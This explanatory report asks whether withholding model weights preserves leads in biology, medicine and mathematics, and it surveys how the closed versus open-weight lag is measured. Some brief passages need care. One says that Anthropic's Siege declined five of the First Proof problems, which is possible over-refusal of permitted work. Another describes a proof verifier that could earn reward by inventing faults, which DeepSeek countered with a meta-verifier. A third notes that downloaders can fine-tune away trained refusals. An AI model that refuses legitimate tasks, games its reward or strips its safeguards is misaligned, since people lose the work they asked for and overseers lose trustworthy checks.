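# Should developers withhold model weights to protect a lead in biology, medicine or mathematics?

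## What does it mean to withhold model weights, and what is a capability lead?

Organisations that train AI models for science must decide whether to publish the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a system for designing drugs by computer, but released neither its weights nor its methods. The company's public deposit, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), is a single PDF. Its 27 pages are mostly results, with little on how others could reproduce them, and the company has no plans to disclose more, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

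In that article, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details". The blogger amorehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that outsiders cannot test the system either, because Isomorphic offers no interface for querying it. Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote that its own drug designers use IsoDDE every day.

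Earlier models in this line were easier to get than IsoDDE, which has no website where the public can run it. DeepMind published the weights of AlphaFold 2, part of its series of programs that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. When it released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it at first offered only a website with a daily quota, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter. DeepMind later gave academics the weights, at its sole discretion and only for non-commercial use, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts.

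### What weights are, and what a downloader can do with them

A model of this kind takes an input, such as a protein's amino acid sequence, and multiplies and adds numbers through many layers to predict an output, such as the positions of the protein's atoms. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them slightly over many examples until the predictions come close to the known answers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat the weights as central to debates about openness because they contain what the model has learned. A competent programmer can rewrite the program from a good description, but recreating the weights requires repeating the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading general-purpose models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

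An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and may sell access to the model, grant access to chosen users, or use it only in-house. People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, but strictly open source requires releasing more, including the training code and a description of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe.

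A paying user of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and keep their data in-house. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this matters a good deal in healthcare and finance, where confidentiality or regulation can rule out sending data to another company. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that some users had similar reasons and also wanted a setup that does not change without warning.

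The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples to suit it to a particular job. Some closed developers sell a form of fine-tuning, but it tends to cost more and allow less. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and three other drug companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, an open replication of AlphaFold 3 from a project that AlQuraishi co-founded, on protein structures from their private archives. The job took under ten weeks and no company had to show its data to another, according to *A new operational standard for industrial federation* by Apheris, the firm that ran the platform. Understanding AI described a plan to share the fine-tuned model only with the companies that contributed data, which would make it a closed model built from open weights.

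Withholding weights also limits how well outsiders can inspect a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is in its first answer. Most methods for estimating that confidence use the probabilities the model computed for the possible answers, but a fully closed model returns only text. A user can ask it to state its confidence, but the stated figure is not guaranteed to match the computed one.

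A downloaded weights file also does not expire, whereas closed developers update their models and retire old ones, which disrupts experiments that depend on them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to tell prime numbers from other numbers. The scores changed by as much as 60% between versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the comparison, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

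Downloaders do need hardware and some expertise, and for the largest models the hardware can amount to a small data centre.

Users like the permanence of published weights, but it also means a developer can't undo publication. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, as DeepMind partly did with AlphaFold 3. Once the weights are public, the developer can ask a hosting site to remove the file, but people who have downloaded it can keep and share their copies. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Licence terms give a developer less control than keeping the weights does. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's later open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

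*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can no longer do once it releases a model's weights: update the filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the system down. The developer also loses control of the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests, because someone who downloads the weights can remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. Closed weights can also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

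### Two kinds of scientific model

Two kinds of model can be good at a science. The first kind, specialised models, learn from scientific data and do one family of tasks. Examples include AlphaFold, IsoDDE, and models that learn from genomes or from formal proofs, which are mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can check line by line. A recent open example is ESMC, which the California research organisation Biohub (2026) trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

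General language models learn from all kinds of text, and some become strong in mathematics or biology as well as in writing and programming. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored high enough for a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model.

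Whether a model is specialised or general affects the decision to withhold it in two ways. First, specialised models can take far less computing power to train. By the figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), an early AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. A rival who wants to copy a specialised model may therefore get the computing power easily but struggle to get good data. Second, a general model's skills are all stored in one file, so its developer cannot release the mathematics and withhold the virology without training a separate version on data with the virology filtered out. The developer of a protein model has to decide only about that model's narrower set of skills.

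### Lag, exclusivity period and rolling lead

Time is the most convenient unit for a lead. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to reach it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction. If an open-weight model with score *S* comes out on date *D*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored *S* or more, then

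lag = *D* − *T*.

In June 2026, this method gave a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 51 on a general index of ability, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The method can measure a lag only after an open model reaches the same score, so it could not yet give one for Claude Fable 5's nine-point lead over GLM-5.2.

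The exclusivity period is how long only the first developer has a capability. It can be shorter than the lag, because a closed competitor can match the capability before an open-weight model does. If one firm gets a capability in January, a second closed firm gets it in March and an open-weight model has it in May, the lag is four months and the exclusivity period is two.

A rolling lead is a lead that persists because the developer keeps reaching new levels, although others soon match each older one. Suppose an invented company reaches a new capability every four months, has no closed competitor, and always sees an open-weight model arrive at the same point four months later. (Four months is Epoch AI's average lag for general models since January 2026.)

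| Capability | Company reaches it | First open-weight model reaches it | Exclusive for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | May 2027 | 4 months |
| B | May 2027 | September 2027 | 4 months |
| C | September 2027 | January 2028 | 4 months |
| D | January 2028 | May 2028 | 4 months |
| E | May 2028 | September 2028 | 4 months |
| F | September 2028 | January 2029 | 4 months |

The open models are behind on every day between January 2027 and January 2029. The company can truthfully advertise a four-month lead throughout, and with enough money and talent it could keep this up for ten years. But it has capability A to itself only until May 2027, and it has none of the other five to itself for more than four months. If the company stops after C, its lead is gone by January 2028. If it instead doubles its pace and the open developers still trail by four months, it holds two exclusive capabilities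 at a time, each for four months.

Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. They write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing for training and *f* is how efficiently that money turns into performance. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same budget produces better performance, so *f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*). Any given level of performance also costs less to reach, so more people reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the same improvement lets the biggest spender reach a level nobody has reached before, so it stays ahead even as others match its earlier results.

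That simple version assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than everyone else and kept some methods secret, both of which lengthen the lead. The lead shrinks when performance nears the maximum possible. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves almost no room for one to be better than another, and the same would happen with a scientific task that can be fully solved. In the simple version, individuals and small laboratories get a capability last, once training it has become cheap enough for them. If the weights are published, they get it on the day of release, provided they can run the model.

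### Three reasons for withholding

Developers and governments have three reasons to keep weights closed: profit, national advantage and the prevention of misuse. More than one can apply to the same model. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 were meant to avoid "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The editor-in-chief of *Nature*, which had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, appeared to suggest biosecurity and ethical concerns as reasons. But the protein engineer Bryce Johnson pointed out in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason.

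If the goal is profit, how long a lead must last depends on what the developer sells. A company that sells access to a model needs to be ahead each time customers choose, which a rolling lead can achieve. A company that uses the model in-house to find drugs needs exclusive use of the capability until it has found and patented a promising molecule. After that, the patent excludes competitors. Isomorphic, which raised $2.1 billion from investors in May 2026, aims to apply IsoDDE to drug discovery.

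Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that one of those investors was the UK Sovereign AI Fund, so a government now has a direct stake in the company's success. The national argument for withholding weights is that a downloadable model helps rival states as much as the country that paid for it. Its supporters have in mind cases like the alleged military use of Meta's models. For a country to benefit, the lead has to last longer than it takes to put the capability to use in laboratories, factories or the armed forces, which is usually slower than signing up customers. The lead also has to hold against foreign developers, whom a national policy of closed weights does not bind.

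In 2023, DeepMind held back parts of AlphaMissense, a model that helps interpret rare genetic diseases, citing the risk of misuse. Zhang describes a later case, in which Anthropic kept its general model Mythos from public release because of its usefulness for cyberattacks. A rolling lead does not prevent misuse, because someone who wants to make a toxin needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. The exclusivity period for the dangerous capability has to last until defences are ready. In software, that may mean the time it takes to find and patch the flaws. The wait could be far longer in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

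## How far behind closed models are open-weight models overall?

Most measurements of the lag are for general language models, because new ones come out every few weeks and are scored on many of the same tests. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in which tests researchers use and how they decide that an open-weight model has caught up.

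### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated the lag of the major open-weight releases since May 2024 by subtracting release dates, as yaroslavvb did. He used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index rather than its main index, where old and new scores are hard to compare because the tests change between versions.

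Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on this index. The first closed model at that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days because he was now counting up to that day instead of stopping when Kimi's weights came out.

The 64-day figure is the time open-weight developers took to reach a particular level, so it is now fixed. The 93-day figure is the age of the best performance a downloader could get on 3 December. It rises by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops. Published estimates use both kinds of figure, often without a label to distinguish them.

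When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the model was 71 days behind closed models. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. American open-weight models therefore trail Chinese ones by about three months.

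A single test can show a very different lag from a broad index. Kimi K3 was three months behind on the broader index, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On that test, the lag would be zero or less. The lag also depends slightly on which release date is used. Moonshot sold access to K3 from 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so counting from the earlier date would shorten the lag by eleven days.

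### Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, and gives each AI model a single number. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-5 scored 150. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In an update in May, it put the average for 2026 at four months.

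The lag has varied widely around these averages. Open-weight developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The rise from three months to four may not mean that the gap grew. It is well within the uncertainty of the first figure, and Epoch changed its method in between. For October, Epoch averaged how long open-weight models took to match each score level, as in the 64-day figure for Kimi. For May, it measured how far behind the best open-weight model was on each date, as in the 93-day figure for Kimi, which tends to give a higher result.

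Epoch's rule for catching up favors open-weight models. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a similar rule in the October analysis, DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4 although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

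Epoch AI's estimate would rise from four months to six if it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The difference in scores also suggests a longer gap. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average in early 2026, and the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress. Epoch's more generous rule is a sensible way to avoid reporting a gap that might be noise, but its errors all understate the gap, so six months is probably the better estimate on this index.

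### Public and private tests

The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much as the catch-up rule. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks split them into nine public ones, whose questions anyone can read, and eight private ones, whose questions the testers mostly keep to themselves. For most of the benchmarks the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points, then measured the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives 4.3 months. (This is the same 130 days that Raschka found for R1.)

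The analysts collected about 110 of these intervals. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

The most likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers train towards the public tests, which they can do without intending to cheat. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and developers that fail to filter them out will train on them by accident. Developers can also keep whichever changes to their training raise the public scores. Either way, the scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Closed developers presumably do some of this too, but they have more paying customers and may care less about benchmarks. Epoch AI offers the same explanation for the weaker results of open-weight models on private tests.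 If it is right, the gap may be even larger on real work than on private tests, since those tests still resemble the tasks that developers train their models on.

Other factors could explain part of the difference. Testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have raised its models' scores. All three of the benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private, so the type of task may matter as well as whether the questions are private.

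An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the hosting explanation less convincing. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran itself on cloud chips. It first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as good as closed models two months older. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to beforehand, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older.

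Individual tests show where the extra six months come from. V4 scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

To combine the tests, CAISI uses an approach from exam design called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

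*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same and approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were more than ten times V4's.

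Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and estimates of its lag behind closed models range from two to six months, depending largely on who chose the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. Using a general index, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 3.4 months. Z.ai itself placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which implies a lag of two months, since Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time.

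CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the best American models are closed and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, leaving out open-weight models that weren't Chinese hardly changed the results from July 2024 onwards.

### Is the lag longer in a specialised field?

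Cyber security is the specialised field with the best measurements, partly because governments want to know how long defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The longer lag comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One imitates a company network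 of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. AISI gives the range results less weight, partly because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

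Epoch's estimate falls at the top of AISI's range. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a cyber version of the ECI and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Here too, the measured gap depends heavily on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires turning flaws into working attacks.

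A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, each based on a real flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

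By December the next Kimi model had closed part of that distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Kimi's weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

Three open-weight models now have both a general lag and a cyber lag:

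| Open-weight model | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on narrow tasks, more than 7 on the main range (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI); 4 on narrow tasks, almost 7 on ranges (AISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days (Raschka) | about 5 months on ranges (AISI) |

GLM-5.2 allows the fairest comparison, because CAISI measured both lags with the same method, and its cyber lag was two months shorter than its general one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber lag of five months is longer than its general lag of 64 days, but the cyber figure comes from ranges that AISI runs itself and the general figure from an index. That difference in testing could explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's cyber lag of 6 to 7 months is also longer than its general lag of four months, but about the same as the six months it gets under the stricter rule. Epoch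 also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Together, these results give little reason to think that the lag in a specialised skill is usually longer than the general lag.

Open-weight models may lag further behind in dangerous skills if their developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Closed developers block many hacking requests, so a developer copying their models would collect few good examples of hacking. The Decoder linked Kimi K3's weak cyber results to accusations that Moonshot had relied on distillation. The same reasoning would apply to hazardous biology. But GLM-5.2's cyber lag was shorter than its general lag, so the effect, if it exists, does not appear in every open-weight model.

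These are all skills of general models. A specialised model such as AlphaFold usually has different competitors. AISI also cautions against generalising from its cyber results to any other capability.

### Models that stay inside the company

Almost all these calculations start counting when a closed model comes out, but the developer had the model before then. In the formula lag = *D* − *T*, the release date is therefore the latest possible value of *T*. If a company had a private model at the same level two months before it released one, the true lag is two months longer than the published figure. There is no matching error in *D*. An open-weight model that is still private does not count as open-weight, so its clock stops on the day the weights come out and no earlier. Unreleased models can therefore only make the published lags too short, which makes each of them a lower bound as far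 as this source of error goes. (A badly configured host can still make a lag look too long.)

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would add almost four months to the lag of an open-weight model that matched o3, and OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it.

Some closed models are left out of the calculation. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, is listed as unreleased in Epoch's data and has no ECI score. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested Claude Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. An index that covers only publicly available models, like the one Raschka used, would exclude Mythos.

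Public release dates can overstate how long the leading developer has a capability to itself, because a closed competitor may have matched it in private months before either company releases anything.

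## How long does a lead in mathematics last?

In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved the same five. The lag was about four months, and it is unusually easy to measure because all three models attempted the same problems.

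*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also reports results on older contests. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of the six problems and part of another, again enough for gold.

The Olympiad results are not quite comparable, because the grading and the limits on the models differed. The contest's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, three former medallists graded OpenAI's, and experts engaged by DeepSeek graded DeepSeek's. The closed models worked within the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours, while DeepSeek limited its model to 16 rounds of writing and checking proofs. The model began with 64 attempted proofs of each problem and ran 64 checks on every one. In each later round it took the 64 best proofs,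 paired each with eight of the critiques it had received, and wrote a new version for every pair. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. A problem that used every round would need about 8,000 proofs and over half a million checks.

Solutions to the July problems had also been online for months by November, so DeepSeek's training data may have included some of them. These differences mostly favor the open-weight model, which suggests that the lead was a little longer than four months. But neither closed model was on sale in July, so paying customers had a shorter lead over downloaders than the companies' own staff did.

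A year later, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models on the 2026 Olympiad problems and published the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cut-off. It cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. Closed models were getting perfect scores by then, so DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached the gold standard but had not caught up with the best models.

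### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Developers usually train a model for mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This works badly for proofs, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs, and used its grades to train a proof generator.

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a public website for contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model attempted them, and mathematicians marked a sample of its proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives its own mark *s*′. If the expert's mark was *s*, the verifier's reward is

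1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

A verifier can earn full reward here by correctly giving a flawed proof a low mark but inventing the fault. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on the meta-verifier's scale, and its marks stayed as accurate as before.

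The generator writes a proof and then marks its own work. Leaving aside a factor for correct formatting, its reward is

*R* = 0.76 *R*ᵧ + 0.24 *R*_z,

where *R*ᵧ is the verifier's mark for the proof and *R*_z measures how accurate the self-assessment is. Suppose the proof is fatally flawed, so *R*ᵧ is 0. If the generator gives itself full marks, *R*_z is also 0 and it earns nothing. If it correctly identifies the flaw, it earns 0.24. If it then repairs the proof and recognises that the new version is correct, it earns 1. Training therefore favours a generator that looks for its own mistakes and fixes them.

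As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot and the verifier needs harder examples to learn from. DeepSeek produced these automatically. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and further runs checked whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest mark held up, the proof got that mark. If no reported fault held up, it got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking altogether.

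Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems. This is weaker evidence than the contest results, because the verifier that graded the answers was also used to train the generator.

### The gap on research problems

Lags have been longer on harder mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred research-level problems with answers that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Early in 2026, Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reported that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind frontier systems in Epoch's results on Tiers 1–3, the main set. Only one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved any problems on Tier 4, the hardest set, and it solved one of 48. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released about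 two weeks before DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Epoch found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well on public tests through the outside host as on DeepSeek's own service, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the result. The host failed so often that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which makes the score less precise but no lower on average.

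OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath, which it funded, may have lengthened the measured lag. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the total. The seven-month figure predates these corrections. But the errors probably did not change the lag much, because a faulty question lowers the scores of an old closed model and a new open-weight model of the same ability by about the same amount.

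A model can get a FrontierMath answer right without being able to prove it. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, requires complete proofs. For its third round, in October 2026, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs on a scale from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof scored worse than no proof. A system counted as solving a problem if its average score on that problem was at least 0.5.

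| System | What it is | Solved | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | academic team's software running GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's closed model on its own | 7 of 10 | yes |
| MerLean | academic team's software | 4 of 10 | yes |
| Siege | Anthropic's software running Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | no |
| Humanize | software running Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | no |

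Every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading closed model of December 2025. On this kind of work, Kimi K3 was therefore more than seven months behind when its weights came out in July. Its lag on Raschka's general index was 95 days.

One round of ten problems leaves a lot of uncertainty, since a system able to solve one such problem in five would still score zero about 11% of the time. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems when run with ProofCouncil. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Humanize had no web search and that Siege declined to answer five of the problems. Siege's score therefore partly reflects caution. But these handicaps would have to be very large to explain the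 whole gap between a system with no correct proofs and one with seven. First Proof considers the gap so wide that it will test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

### The proofs of 2026

In the second half of 2026, closed models solved famous open problems, and most of the solutions came from two companies' models. Those companies' results give some idea of how long one closed developer can stay ahead of another.

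VP ≠ VNP is the clearest case. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that certain formulas cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. The standard example is the permanent of a square table of numbers, whose formula is that of the determinant without the minus signs. Computers can find a determinant quickly, but Valiant suspected that the work needed for a permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved him right on 23 November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that the two releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart.

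OpenAI's proof came second, with about 440,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. OpenAI almost certainly had most of this ready before Anthropic published. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so neither company is likely to have simply copied the other. Anthropic's public lead lasted less than four hours. Its private lead could have been weeks, or OpenAI could have finished first and published late.

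Both companies had an earlier result in the same area to start from. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on 1 August, included a new lower bound on the work needed to compute a permanent, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson picked out in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. The bound was far weaker than the November theorem, but Anthropic had almost four months to study it.

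The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are a messier example. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations' solutions "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, 73 days later, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

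Seventy-three days overstates OpenAI's lead, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on the problem before OpenAI published. Live Science also reported Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI had adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either word of the idea was enough to help a competitor, as Buckmaster's account implies, or the two groups were pursuing the same method separately.

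Most of the year's results can't be dated in this way. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Once a proof is public, a competitor has little reason to find it again, so nobody will learn how long Anthropic would have needed. Anthropic did have a strong model. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, recounts that two computer scientists had posted record-breaking algorithms for two classic problems the day before, and that the crucial idea came from an Anthropic model.

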